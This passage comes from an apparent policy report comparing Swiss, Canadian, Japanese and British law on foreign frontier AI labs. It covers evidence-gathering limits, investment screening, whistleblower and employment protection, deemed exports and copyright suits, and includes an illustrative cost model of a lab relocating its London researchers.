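The interview would probably break Article 271, because questioning a witness is an official act in Switzerland and the investigator would be doing it there for a foreign state without Swiss approval. The researcher's willingness to talk makes little difference. The US State Department's *Switzerland Judicial Assistance Information* warns that even voluntary depositions (formal interviews under oath) need approval from the Federal Department of Justice and Police. Lawyers who proceed without it risk arrest. A video call from Washington would probably break Article 271 too, because the researcher would still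 be answering in Zurich.

The lab can't safely do the investigator's job either. If its Swiss lawyer interviewed the researcher and sent the notes to Washington, the facts would resemble the 1988 case. The 2021 ruling could apply to a manager who sent the department a list of staff and the models they used, because the list would contain information about other people. Fischer and Hondius add that the authorities have prosecuted people in Switzerland for forwarding foreign court summonses and similar documents to others in the country, so a Zurich lawyer would have to consider that risk before passing a binding American order to a colleague in the same office.

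The investigator could ask for Swiss help instead. In a civil case, according to a leaflet from the Zurich courts, the request goes to the canton's central authority, which forwards it to the Federal Office of Justice with its opinion. A criminal investigator would use the 1973 US-Swiss mutual assistance treaty. Swiss authorities generally compel evidence under it only if the suspected conduct would also be a crime in Switzerland, and letting a French colleague use an AI model is not a crime there.

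It may be quicker to interview a willing researcher outside Switzerland, for example in San Francisco. Orrick's *Depositions in Switzerland* (2024) lists this as an option in civil cases. Fischer and Hondius report that Swiss officials accept a simple invitation to a hearing abroad, provided that nobody threatens the witness with a penalty for refusing.

Switzerland may loosen its rules for civil cases. Mondaq's *Proposed Swiss law amendment facilitates navigation of blocking statutes* describes a draft that would let foreign authorities question witnesses in civil proceedings without prior authorisation, though the change would not help a criminal investigator.

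Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code protects the researcher better than it protects the lab's records. The parent company's logs of who used the model are probably in the US, where an investigator can demand them with an ordinary subpoena. The article also probably wouldn't stop a lab from obeying an order like the June one, because any employer can disable an employee's account. Convictions are fairly rare too, with 35 recorded sanctions between 1976 and 2017.

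### Warning a foreign government from Zurich

Article 273 of the same code punishes anyone who makes a manufacturing or trade secret available to a foreign official agency, organisation or private enterprise, according to droit-bilingue.ch's translation. The penalties are similar to those in Article 271.

Britain's AISI is a foreign official agency, so a Zurich researcher who emailed it an unreleased model's test results could face prosecution in Switzerland. Travelling to London first would not remove the risk. CMS's *Selling Swiss bank customers confidential data* describes a Federal Tribunal ruling that Article 273 applies even when the person acts entirely abroad.

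The researcher would have some defences. The secret must have a sufficient connection to Switzerland, and test results that belong to a Californian company may not have one. The owner of a secret can also usually agree to share it, which is why a Zurich office can send its work to an American parent. Article 273 does little to help the Swiss government keep research in the country.

Switzerland has used the article against a whistleblower. In 1973 Stanley Adams, a manager at the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche in Basel, told the European Commission that the company was breaking competition law in its vitamin business. The Commission later fined Roche. Swiss police arrested Adams when he visited the country, and in 1976 a court gave him a suspended prison sentence for passing on the company's secrets.

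Swiss employment law would give someone like Adams little protection today. Switzerland has no statute like Britain's that protects private-sector whistleblowers in general. Courts expect employees to raise a concern with the employer first, then with the authorities, and to go public only as a last resort. An employer that dismisses someone in retaliation may owe up to six months' pay in compensation, but the dismissal normally stands. Britain does not cap this compensation. In 2020 the Swiss parliament rejected, for the second time, a bill to set out clearer rules.

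Researchers who never report anything also have weak protection. An employer in Zurich can generally dismiss them with the agreed notice, without having to prove a good reason.

### Who can buy a Swiss lab?

Switzerland had no general system for screening foreign investment until its parliament passed the Investment Screening Act on 19 December 2025. SECO, the government's economics department, expects the Act to take effect in 2027 (*Investment Screening*).

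The Act covers only buyers controlled by a foreign state. Parliament considered including private buyers but decided against it, according to Walder Wyss' *Switzerland introduces investment screening (FDI)* (2025). If one American AI company bought another that had a Zurich office, Swiss ministers could not review the purchase under the Act, unlike British ministers in the same position.

A Gulf state's investment fund, by contrast, might need approval in Bern even for a deal signed in California, because the Act can cover the takeover of a foreign group that has a Swiss subsidiary, according to Walder Wyss. But the business must also be in a critical sector. The examples in Mondaq's *Swiss Parliament Approves Investment Screening Act* include military and dual-use goods, power grids, telecommunications and health, but not AI. A frontier lab would probably avoid review unless its Swiss work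 fell into one of those sectors. The Swiss Federal Council's *Investment Screening Ordinance* (2026), a draft that went out for consultation in June, will also exempt investors from certain states.

Switzerland has no general AI law that could fill the gap. In February 2025 the Federal Council chose to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention and make limited changes to existing laws.

### Canada can review a new office

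Britain's National Security and Investment Act covers acquisitions, so it generally gives ministers no power over an American lab opening its own London office. The national security review in the Investment Canada Act also covers a foreign company that sets up a business in Canada, and can apply if the company has a place of operations, employees or assets there. Canadian ministers can forbid the investment, attach conditions or order the company to leave.

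In November 2024 the Canadian government ordered TikTok, the Chinese-owned video service, to close its Canadian subsidiary, which had offices in Toronto and Vancouver, though Canadians could keep using the app. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, objected that the risks from the app would remain while the company became harder to hold to account. In January 2026 the Federal Court set the order aside and sent the decision back to the minister.

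Geist's objection would also apply to a frontier lab. Canada could close a Toronto research office on security grounds, but the lab could keep offering its models to Canadians, and inspectors would have fewer of its staff within their jurisdiction.

The Act also has an economic test that Britain lacks. A foreign company that takes over a large Canadian business must show that the deal is likely to be of "net benefit" to Canada. For most private American buyers, the test applies to businesses worth about C$2 billion or more. Ministers can consider the effect on jobs, technology and product development, and can accept binding promises about them. If an American lab wanted to buy Cohere, the Toronto AI company, ministers could ask the lab to keep research in Canada without having to identify a security threat.

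In March 2025, during a trade dispute with Washington, Canada added economic security to its national security guidelines. Officials now consider whether a deal would undermine Canada's economy by tying the business more closely to a foreign economy. This test could cover most American purchases of Canadian AI companies. The guidelines also list AI as a sensitive technology.

### Canadian researchers can leave, but have little protection if they stay

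In Canada, employment law for a private lab is mostly provincial. Since October 2021 Ontario has banned most non-compete clauses, with exceptions for senior executives and some people who sell a business. A Toronto researcher can therefore usually join a rival as soon as the notice period ends, while a DeepMind colleague in London may have to wait longer. The Toronto researcher must still keep the former employer's trade secrets.

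This makes it easier for researchers to threaten to leave, but those who stay have less protection in Ontario, where an employer can usually dismiss someone without a reason if it gives enough notice or pay.

Canada has no general whistleblower statute for the private sector. The federal Public Servants Disclosure Protection Act covers government employees. Section 425.1 of the Criminal Code, which also covers private companies, makes it a crime to punish or threaten an employee for reporting an offence to law enforcement, with a maximum sentence of five years. It would protect a researcher who told the police about illegal hacking, but not one who told the Canadian AI Safety Institute that a model had failed a voluntary safety test. British law also has gaps for such a researcher, but it at least covers reports of likely dangers to health and safety.

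Canada came close to regulating AI development through the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which the government introduced in June 2022 as part of a larger bill. It would have covered designing, developing and selling AI systems in the course of international or interprovincial trade. Most of its duties concerned "high-impact" systems, and ministers later proposed adding duties for general-purpose models. An engineering team in Toronto might then have come under federal AI law because of what it built there.

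The bill died in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister that May, said the government would not bring it back in its old form and wanted to avoid focusing too much on regulation. Canada entered 2026 with no general AI statute and relied on a voluntary code for advanced AI systems and on the safety institute, which cannot compel a lab to hand over a model.

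### Suing OpenAI in Ontario

Canadian news publishers, including the *Toronto Star*, the *Globe and Mail* and CBC/Radio-Canada, sued OpenAI in Ontario in 2024. They accused it of copying their articles to train its models and breaking the terms of use on their websites. OpenAI argued that the case belonged in an American court.

In November 2025 Justice Kimmel of the Ontario Superior Court allowed the claims to go ahead against six OpenAI companies but dismissed them against four others. She had to examine each company separately. Under Canadian law, a court can presume that it has jurisdiction if a recognised link connects the defendant or the dispute to the province. The defendant can then try to show that the link is too weak.

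Sookman (2025), a Canadian copyright lawyer, describes the three links to Ontario that Justice Kimmel found. Some of the OpenAI companies carried on business there, the publishers had an arguable case that some of the copying happened there, and the website terms had arguably created contracts there. To find that the companies carried on business in Ontario, the court relied entirely on things OpenAI did online or on paper, such as collecting data from Canadian websites, advertising, and signing up customers in the province, and did not need to find a research site or even a sales office.

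The publishers' law firm, Lenczner Slaght, welcomed the result. Its summary, *Canadian Courts Have Jurisdiction to Address Misappropriation by AI Companies* (2025), quotes the judge's remark that "Internet based businesses are ubiquitous". OpenAI also failed to persuade the judge that the US was clearly a better place for the trial.

Sookman thought part of the ruling was wrong. He reads two Supreme Court of Canada decisions, *Chevron* and *H.M.B. Holdings*, as requiring a company to have a physical presence in a province to count as carrying on business there. If he is right, a local office matters much more than Justice Kimmel thought. But the Ontario Court of Appeal dismissed OpenAI's appeal on 13 November 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026). A group of publishers had also sued Anthropic in Ontario a month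 earlier, according to CP24's *News publishers launch copyright suit against AI company Anthropic in Ontario* (2026).

For now, a lab can face a lawsuit in Ontario without having an office there, but Justice Kimmel left open whether Canadian copyright law covers what the lab did. Another court soon answered that question in a case four authors had brought against Meta over the training of its Llama models. Entangled Text's *Canadian court strikes authors' Meta AI lawsuit* (2026) reports that the Federal Court threw out the case on 24 November because the copying and training had happened in the US. Similar claims against Meta continue in British Columbia and Quebec.

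The two results conflict less than they seem to. Sookman explains that only the place of copying mattered in earlier Federal Court cases about the right to reproduce a work. An Ontario judge may therefore have the power to hear the publishers' case and still decide that Canadian copyright does not cover training on an American server. The publishers also have contract claims, which don't depend on the server's location in the same way.

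A Toronto research site could change whether Canadian copyright law applies, because engineers there might make copies in Canada. An office would also give the publishers suing OpenAI assets to seize if they won and OpenAI refused to pay.

### Japan's test for deemed exports

Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act has its own deemed-export rule. It depends mainly on where a person lives or works and on who has influence over them, whereas the American rule depends mainly on nationality.

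A company in Japan needs a licence to give controlled technology to a "non-resident", even inside Japan. Timewell, a Japanese vendor that publishes compliance guides, says that foreigners count as residents if they work at an office in Japan or have stayed for six months. A French researcher who joins a lab's Tokyo office therefore becomes a resident on starting work, while a French colleague visiting from Paris for a week remains a non-resident.

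In 2021 the economy ministry, METI, extended the rule to some residents under strong foreign influence. METI's *Request for Your Cooperation for Compliance* (2021), a handout for new university staff, describes the people it covers:

- someone under a contract that puts them under the control of a foreign government, company or university
- someone who depends financially on a foreign government, for example through a large grant
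- someone acting in Japan on a foreign government's instructions.

A Japanese citizen can fall into any of these groups. Employers must ask all staff who might see controlled technology, whatever their nationality, whether they belong to one. This avoids some of the discrimination problem that an American order would create in London.

The handout also says that a foreign-owned company in Japan does not count as a foreign company. A researcher employed by OpenAI's Japanese subsidiary therefore isn't under foreign control just because the parent is in San Francisco. A researcher on loan to Tokyo who still has a contract with the parent is a harder case, and the lab would have to check METI's detailed rules.

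Breaking Japan's law is punishable by up to ten years in prison, according to Timewell. But it applies only to controlled technology, and Japan's list, like Britain's, rests largely on international agreements that do not name model weights, so most conversations about training a general model would need no licence. If Japan did list weights, its law would give officials more control than Britain's does over who could see them inside the country.

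Japan also requires companies to notify the government before they transfer certain important technologies abroad. *Introduction Of A Prior Notification System For Overseas Technology Transfers* (Matsumoto, 2024) describes the draft rules, which were due to start that December in fields such as semiconductors. The first list covered mainly components and materials, not AI. Early notice may be more useful than a ban to a host state worried about losing research, because ministers can talk to the company before the transfer.

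### Cooperation under the AI Promotion Act

Japan passed its first general AI law, the AI Promotion Act, in May 2025. The act set up a headquarters under the prime minister to direct AI policy and required the government to write a national plan. Companies that develop or use AI must cooperate with government measures. Officials can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance.

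The Act has no penalties. If OpenAI refused to answer questions about an unreleased model, officials could criticise the company but could not use the Act to fine it or stop its work. Japan's AI Safety Institute can't demand a model either.

Informal pressure can still work on a company that wants Japanese customers. In October 2025 the government asked OpenAI not to infringe Japanese copyright with Sora 2, a video generator that had produced clips of well-known anime characters. The digital minister, Masaaki Taira, said the government could use the new Act if the company did not improve matters. OpenAI had already promised copyright owners more control. But the dispute was about a product anyone could see, and officials would find it harder to press a company over research they didn't know about.

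Japanese copyright law is much more permissive than Britain's about training AI models. Since 2019 it has allowed companies to copy works for data analysis, even for commercial purposes, unless this unreasonably harms the copyright owner. A lab could therefore copy some works for training on a server in Tokyo when the same copying on a server in London would probably infringe copyright.

### Clearances, whistleblowers and unions in Japan

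A separate law, in force since May 2025, created security clearances for people who handle secret government information about economic security, such as weaknesses in important infrastructure. If a candidate consents, officials check their finances, criminal record and foreign connections. Leaking the information is punishable by up to five years in prison.

This system lets the government share secrets with a lab's staff, for example to help them test whether a model could attack a power grid. It doesn't let officials classify the lab's own model or decide who works on it. A government that wanted to vet everyone with access to model weights would need another law.

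Japan's protection for whistleblowers became much stronger on 1 December 2026, when amendments to the Whistleblower Protection Act took effect. If a company dismisses or disciplines someone within a year of a protected report, the courts now presume that it did so in retaliation. Managers responsible for such a dismissal can face up to six months in prison, and the company a fine of up to ¥30 million. In Britain, a whistleblower normally has to rely on a tribunal claim.

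The Japanese Act protects a narrower range of reports. It covers offences and some other punishable breaches of about 500 listed laws. It would probably protect a researcher who reported an illegal export, but it would not protect one who revealed that a lab had refused to cooperate under the AI Promotion Act, because that refusal carries no penalty.

Japan's ordinary employment law also protects employees strongly. A dismissal is void unless the employer has an objectively reasonable ground and the decision is socially acceptable. If the dismissal is void, the employee legally keeps the job and can claim unpaid wages, whereas a British employer can usually pay compensation instead of reinstating the employee.

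Japanese unions also don't need to win a ballot before an employer must negotiate. Even a small union can demand talks on behalf of its members, and an employer that refuses without good reason breaks the law. A union at IBM's Japanese subsidiary used these rules after the company started using AI to help set pay. In 2024, four years after the union complained to a labour commission, IBM agreed to disclose the factors used by the system. A similar union at an American lab's Tokyo office could start negotiations much sooner than DeepMind's staff, though it would have no right to choose the lab's customers.

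### Strong law and frontier researchers rarely coincide

Japan is the clearest case of a country with strong laws but few known frontier researchers. Its AI statute is weak, but its rules on dismissal, retaliation, unions and technology transfer would all give a large research team, or the government, more power than Britain's rules would. The American labs' known presence in Tokyo looks mostly commercial. Canadian ministers can review a new office under investment law, but Canada similarly has few American frontier teams for them to review.

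Of the three countries, Switzerland has the strongest evidence of frontier work, in Zurich. Yet it has no law on AI development, its government will have no power to screen private buyers, and researchers have little protection if they speak out. Swiss law is strict mainly with foreign officials who come to collect evidence.

| | Britain | Switzerland | Canada | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law on AI development | No frontier AI statute | No general AI statute | Federal bill died in 2025 | 2025 Act relies on cooperation, with no penalties |
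| Dismissal | Employer needs a fair reason after a qualifying period | Generally no special reason needed | In Ontario, notice or pay is usually enough | Void without a good reason |
| Private-sector whistleblowers | Broad categories; uncapped compensation | No general statute; compensation capped at six months' pay | No general statute; crime to punish reports to law enforcement | Listed offences only; criminal penalties for retaliation |
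| Foreign investment | Security review of acquisitions, including by private buyers | State-controlled buyers only, expected from 2027 | Security review includes new offices; economic test for large takeovers | Foreign buyers in sensitive sectors may need prior clearance |
| Most distinctive rule for a lab | Statutory union recognition | Article 271 on foreign official acts | Power to order a new foreign business to close | Deemed exports based on residence and foreign influence |
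| Evidence of US-owned frontier research | Thousands of staff, mainly at DeepMind | A smaller presence in Zurich | Limited | Limited; mostly commercial |

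## Can a lab avoid a host state's rules by moving the work?

British rules on research bind the people at Platform 37 only while they work there. A lab that dislikes a new rule can obey it, accept the penalty, ask the US government for help or move the work to another country. If moving is cheaper than obeying, the lab will probably move. The British government's leverage therefore depends on how much leaving would cost the lab and how much the government demands.

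If Google moved its training work out of Britain, it would still have to answer for what its London staff did before they left, and the EU's rules on models sold in Europe would still apply. But a British licence for future training work would have no effect, because nobody would be doing that work in Britain.

### Mines and bank accounts

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the Harvard economist Raymond Vernon described how a host government's bargaining power can grow after a company invests. Before a company digs a copper mine, several countries may want the investment, so governments offer low taxes and few conditions. Once the company has spent its money, it can't move the mine, so the government can demand more. The company will accept the new terms as long as it earns more by staying than by leaving. Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain" because the original terms go out of date.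 Chile bought majority stakes in its big American-owned copper mines in the late 1960s and nationalised them in 1971.

A bank account is the opposite case because its owner can empty it in minutes. If a government taxes deposits heavily, depositors may soon withdraw most of their money.

Researchers fall between money and a mine in how easily a company can move its work elsewhere. They move much more slowly than money because they have homes, partners with jobs and children at school. But a lab pays them monthly and can stop, whereas a mining company pays for a shaft in advance. If Google told a London team to move to California, some of its members would resign and join a rival in London, so Britain would keep them. Google's fear of losing them gives Britain some leverage that it would not have over money.

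Vernon's pattern may also be weaker in industries where technology changes quickly. In 1987 Stephen Kobrin, a business professor, tested it on American manufacturers' subsidiaries in developing countries and did not find the steady growth in host power that was typical of mining. Hosts kept needing new technology from the parent company. Frontier AI looks more like manufacturing than mining in this respect, because researchers in London need the parent's newest models and enormous amounts of computing power every year.

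### A worked example with 1,000 researchers

The figures in this example are illustrative, not estimates of any lab's real costs. A lab has 1,000 researchers in London and is considering moving all their work to California.

- Half the researchers refuse to relocate.
- Moving each willing researcher costs £200,000, including visas, housing and higher pay.
- Replacing each researcher who refuses costs £2 million, including recruitment, signing awards and the work lost while the new person learns the job. For comparison, OpenAI's British arm spent an average of £2.3 million per employee in 2025.
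- The lab looks five years ahead and ignores interest.

Moving 500 people costs £100 million and replacing the other 500 costs £1 billion, for a total of £1.1 billion, or £220 million a year over five years. The lab should obey if the government's demand costs it £50 million a year, perhaps for inspections and record-keeping, but move if the demand costs £400 million a year because it delays every new model.

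The same calculation works for any team. If *N* is the number of researchers, *s* the share who refuse to move, *m* the cost of moving one person and *c* the cost of replacing one, then leaving costs *N* × [(1 − *s*) × *m* + *s* × *c*]. Dividing this by the number of years gives the yearly cost of the host state's rules above which leaving is cheaper. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

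| Assumption changed | Cost of leaving | Yearly demand above which the lab leaves |
|---|---|---|
| None | £1,100 million | £220 million |
| Moving a willing person costs £400,000 | £1,200 million | £240 million |
| Only 10% refuse | £380 million | £76 million |
| 80% refuse | £1,640 million | £328 million |
| Replacing a person costs £500,000 | £350 million | £70 million |
| Replacing a person costs £5 million | £2,600 million | £520 million |

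The result depends mainly on the cost of replacing staff who refuse to move. Doubling the cost of relocation hardly changes it. The share of staff who refuse matters a lot, but only because replacing someone costs ten times as much as moving them.

A lab may not need to replace everyone it loses. Suppose existing staff in California could take over the work of 400 of the 500 people who refused. The lab would then need to replace only 100, and leaving would cost £300 million. Any demand that cost the lab more than £60 million a year would be reason enough to leave. All three leading labs have large teams in California, so this may be the most realistic version of the example. Outsiders can't easily measure Britain's leverage, because only the lab knows how much of London's work its other teams could do.

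The scope of a rule also matters, because the lab could move only the jobs it covers. If a rule covered only the 50 people who test models for dangerous abilities, moving those jobs would cost £55 million, or £11 million a year, on the original assumptions. A government would have more leverage with a rule that covered most of the office but cost little to obey.

British law would slow the move down but not prevent it. An employer planning at least 100 redundancies at one site within 90 days must start consulting staff representatives at least 45 days before the first dismissal. If it fails to consult properly, a tribunal can award each affected employee up to 180 days' pay. The delay gives ministers time to negotiate.

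### Why DeepMind stayed in London

DeepMind could have moved to California after Google bought it in 2014. *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis kept the lab in London mainly because Britain had talented people whom American companies were overlooking. DeepMind therefore expected little competition for them for four or five years. Hassabis also wanted to show that a British lab could succeed, and thought that people from "20 square miles of the U.S." should not be the only ones building AI.

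Mustafa Suleyman, another founder, gave a further reason when DeepMind had only about 250 staff. In Business Insider's *DeepMind cofounder*, he credited some of the company's success to its distance from Silicon Valley's way of doing things.

The commercial reason for staying in London has weakened. Hassabis acknowledges that the American companies have noticed London's researchers and opened offices there, so Google now has to compete for them. But the competition also makes leaving riskier, because researchers who refused to move to California could find another frontier job in London.

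The other reasons were largely Hassabis's own convictions. He gave this account in April 2026 and stopped running the lab in August. A host state can't rely on a founder's loyalty to a city once someone else makes the decisions.

The new offices suggest that the companies expect to stay, but they too are a fairly weak obstacle to leaving. The Decoder's *OpenAI opens London office with room for over 500 employees* puts OpenAI's King's Cross lease at roughly 8,200 square metres. At an assumed rent of £100 per square foot, that would cost about £9 million a year, compared with the £258 million the company spent on its London staff in 2025. Even a long lease would therefore be a small part of the cost of leaving, and a tenant can often sublet. Google could fill DeepMind's desks with Search or YouTube staff.

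### What Google has already moved

Google has shown that it can move control of research without moving the researchers. Albergotti (2025), in *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments*, reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu's move to Mountain View came with a new job as chief AI architect, meant to get models into Google's products faster. T-VINE's *Turkish AI pioneer Koray Kavukcuoglu takes the helm at Google DeepMind*, citing Reuters, reports that he has had the final say on major DeepMind decisions since the August 2026 reorganisation.

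Staff disagree with Google about what this means. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) quotes DeepMind engineers who see a gradual transfer of power to California, and workers who describe a "background pressure" of things moving there. Google denies this. Its spokesperson said that much of DeepMind's leadership would stay in London and that the lab would keep its research autonomy.

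Google was worried about slow products and late models, and nothing in these accounts suggests that it was escaping a British rule. But the episode matters for Britain's leverage because Google put the person in charge of Gemini beyond the reach of a British summons, at a tiny fraction of the cost of relocating 1,000 researchers.

A second change in 2026 was a planned transfer within Google that would not necessarily involve anyone leaving Britain. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that Google planned to move a responsibility team of about 90 people in early September from DeepMind to global affairs, the department that handles lobbying and public policy. The team checks models for risks such as help with chemical or biological weapons. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* describes concerns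 that the team would lose independence and access. Helen King, who leads the team, said its work, staffing, computing power and access to DeepMind would stay the same.

The transfer moved people between departments at Google, and there is no evidence that it moved them to another country. It still matters to anyone drafting a rule, because a law addressed to "DeepMind" might miss the people who test DeepMind's models. A law that covered the testing itself would apply to them in either department, as long as they worked in Britain.

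### When researchers move and offices stay

Individual researchers move to rival labs more often than a whole lab leaves a country. Nolan reports that three London scientists, John Jumper, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, recently left DeepMind for Anthropic. All three had worked on AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, for which Jumper shared a Nobel prize. Employees told Nolan that some colleagues were leaving because they hoped to get rich when rival labs went public. Google has offered some staff large retention bonuses, which suggests it considers them expensive to replace.

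A lab may open an office to hire a particular team, as OpenAI did in Zurich. It hired Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai from DeepMind and let them stay in the city instead of requiring them to move to San Francisco. The three had worked together for years and helped create the Vision Transformer, an influential method for analysing images. All three soon left for Meta.

This history supports both sides. Researchers with rare skills can make a lab come to them, which helps a host city. But if a government writes its rules around one lab's local team, that team could have a new employer before the rules take effect. The government would do better to regulate the work regardless of who the employer is.

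A lab may treat its data centres differently from its offices. OpenAI announced its larger London office within days of pausing Stargate UK, its main British data centre project. OpenAI said it would proceed with the project when "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs*, 2026).

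Vernon's theory fits the data centre well. A company has the most bargaining power before it builds, and OpenAI named regulation as one of its conditions then. Once a data centre is running, the owner can move the chips but not the building or the power connection. OpenAI may also have had reasons it didn't state, since Bloomberg notes that it was cutting ambitious spending plans before an expected share sale. Even so, it was willing to expand its British research team without the British data centre, so the two decisions were largely separate.

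### What Britain got from courting Anthropic

Governments also weaken their own position when they compete for labs. In early 2026 Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon because it would not drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) argues that this might have been an ordinary contract dispute, in which the buyer chose another supplier. The Pentagon did sign a contract with OpenAI, but it also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

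London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, inviting the company to expand in the city. City AM's *Sadiq Khan invites Anthropic to move to London* reports that the letter praised the company's approach to safety. Quinn's *Anthropic Announces Major UK Expansion* reports that Khan also promised a "stable, proportionate and pro-innovation environment". Officials at the science department then drew up proposals ranging from a bigger office to a dual listing, in which Anthropic would sell shares in London as well as New York. City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash* reports that Downing Street supported the proposals, which officials intended to present to Amodei in late May.

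Anthropic announced the 800-person office in April, before that visit. Quinn treats this as a sign that the government's efforts were working. That may be right, but companies usually spend months choosing and negotiating an office of that size, and Anthropic attributed its decision to Britain's AI talent and its institutions' understanding of safety.

The share sale went less well for London. Anthropic chose the Nasdaq exchange in New York, though it appointed a platform to offer shares to British investors (Law360, *Anthropic Taps RetailBook For UK Shares Offer As Part Of IPO*). It then declined to give AISI its newest model to test (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*), before raising $81 billion in November (The Irish Times, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing*).

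Britain therefore gained office jobs but no dual listing and no dependable access to models. It probably couldn't have gained much more, because its invitation asked for so little. Khan was offering Anthropic an escape from political pressure, and a demand for compulsory testing would have undermined that offer.

In mining, host governments tend to hold back their demands until the company has sunk its money into the site. With research that point may never come, because a lab decides every year where to put its next hundred people. Ministers who want those jobs have a reason to keep postponing their demands.

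### Becoming an "indispensable partner"

In her April 2026 speech on AI sovereignty, Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, argued that Britain should gain leverage by becoming a "keystone in the global tech architecture", a partner that others can't do without. Her two main proposals were more support for British AI companies and closer work with other middle-sized powers. She made the same argument in June in *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week*.

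In the worked example, becoming indispensable means making London's researchers harder to replace. Some of Kendall's policies could do that indirectly. The government's Sovereign AI fund has £500 million to invest in British companies and offers them time on public supercomputers. One of its first investments was in Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver, a leading scientist in DeepMind's early years. If more such companies succeed, researchers who don't want to follow Google to California will have more places to work, and a larger share will probably refuse to move.

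The speech was less clear about what Britain would do with its leverage. Kendall called proposals to pause AI a "double betrayal" of British talent and interests, and named no conditions that foreign labs would have to accept. She presented AISI as one of the country's great strengths, but AISI's access depends on what the labs and the US government allow.

Just Security's *Trading Sovereignty for Scale* makes a similar criticism of the technology deal that Britain and the US announced in September 2025, which promised $200 billion of American investment. It argues that Britain had strong research and talent but negotiated as if it were weak, and made itself more dependent on American suppliers. The criticism is fair about Britain's strengths, but it may underestimate how much British researchers need computing power that American companies mostly control.

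Saqib Bhatti, a former Conservative technology minister, took the opposite view to Kendall. In Shehadi's *UK seeks AI sovereignty while US tech companies expand in London*, he argues that Britain should work with the US instead of trying to depend on it less, partly because Britain needs American computing capacity and help against hostile states.

### How visas affect the cost of moving

Immigration rules affect how many researchers can refuse to move and how easily a lab can transfer the others. Many foreign researchers in Britain have a Skilled Worker visa, which ties them to a sponsoring employer. If the job ends, the Home Office normally gives them up to 60 days to find another sponsor or leave. A French researcher on this visa who is told to move to California might therefore agree to avoid a hurried job search. Researchers with a Global Talent visa can change jobs freely, so they can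 refuse more easily.

Kendall offered visa decisions within one working day and up to ten free visas for research staff to companies backed by Sovereign AI. This helps British start-ups compete with Google. Feryal Clark, a former AI minister, told Shehadi that the government was also working on new visa arrangements to help American technology companies bring in staff from overseas. These would make London more attractive to labs without making it harder for them to leave. Giving foreign researchers longer to find a new sponsor would increase Britain's leverage more, because more of them could risk refusing a transfer.

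The H-1B, the best-known American work visa, has an annual cap for most companies. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications, initially for a year. Just Security mentions calls for Britain to respond by promoting itself as a better destination for talent. In the worked example, charging that fee for all 500 people who moved would add less than £40 million to a £1.1 billion bill, so the fee alone would not keep a lab in London.

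A lab moving its own staff would probably use the L-1 visa instead, which has no annual cap and is for people who have worked for the same corporate group abroad for at least a year. Specialists can generally stay for five years. But the move could leave foreign staff more exposed to US government decisions. A French researcher on an L-1 in San Francisco would still be a "foreign person" under an export order like the one of June 2026, and would lose the right to live in the US if the job ended.

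### What happens when AI does more of the research?

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If AI can do a growing share of the work, a lab that leaves London will need to replace fewer people.

As a crude illustration, if AI could do 26% of the work of the 500 researchers who refused to move in the worked example, the lab would replace 370 people instead of 500. Leaving would cost £840 million, and the smallest yearly demand that would make the lab leave would fall from £220 million to £168 million. If AI could do 80% of their work, the lab would replace only 100 people and that demand would fall to £60 million.

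Automated work is also easier to move. An AI agent that runs experiments for a London team already runs on the parent company's computers, which are mostly in the US. Moving its work to a team in California could be as simple as giving someone there control of the agent, whereas human researchers asked to move might stay in London for their families or leave for a competitor such as OpenAI.

The counter-argument is that the remaining human experts become more valuable. If one researcher directs agents that do the work of four people, losing that researcher interrupts four times as much work. The economist Michael Kremer made a related point in 1993 with his "O-ring theory", named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. He argued that when every step in a process has to go right, improving the other steps makes a skilled person at the remaining step more valuable.

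In the worked example, the two effects could cancel out. Suppose 250 researchers with AI can do what 1,000 did before, and half of them refuse to move. If replacing each researcher who refuses now costs £8 million, leaving costs £1.025 billion, almost the same as at the start. Automation reduces the host state's leverage only if the number of people a lab needs falls faster than the cost of replacing each one rises.

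Recent events suggest that a few people still matter a great deal. Alphabet's shares fell by around 5% on the day it announced that Hassabis would step back and that its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving (Nolan 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). This evidence is imperfect because investors were also worried about Google's late models. These experts may also become less important, since AI could eventually do their remaining tasks.

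Even if the experts stay valuable, fewer people will have bargaining power. A lab can negotiate privately with 125 researchers and offer each millions of pounds to move. By then, most of the 1,200 people the unions want to represent at DeepMind might be much easier to replace. In a strike, managers in California could use AI agents to keep some of the work going, which would weaken Sofia Liguori's argument that labs can't risk strikes.
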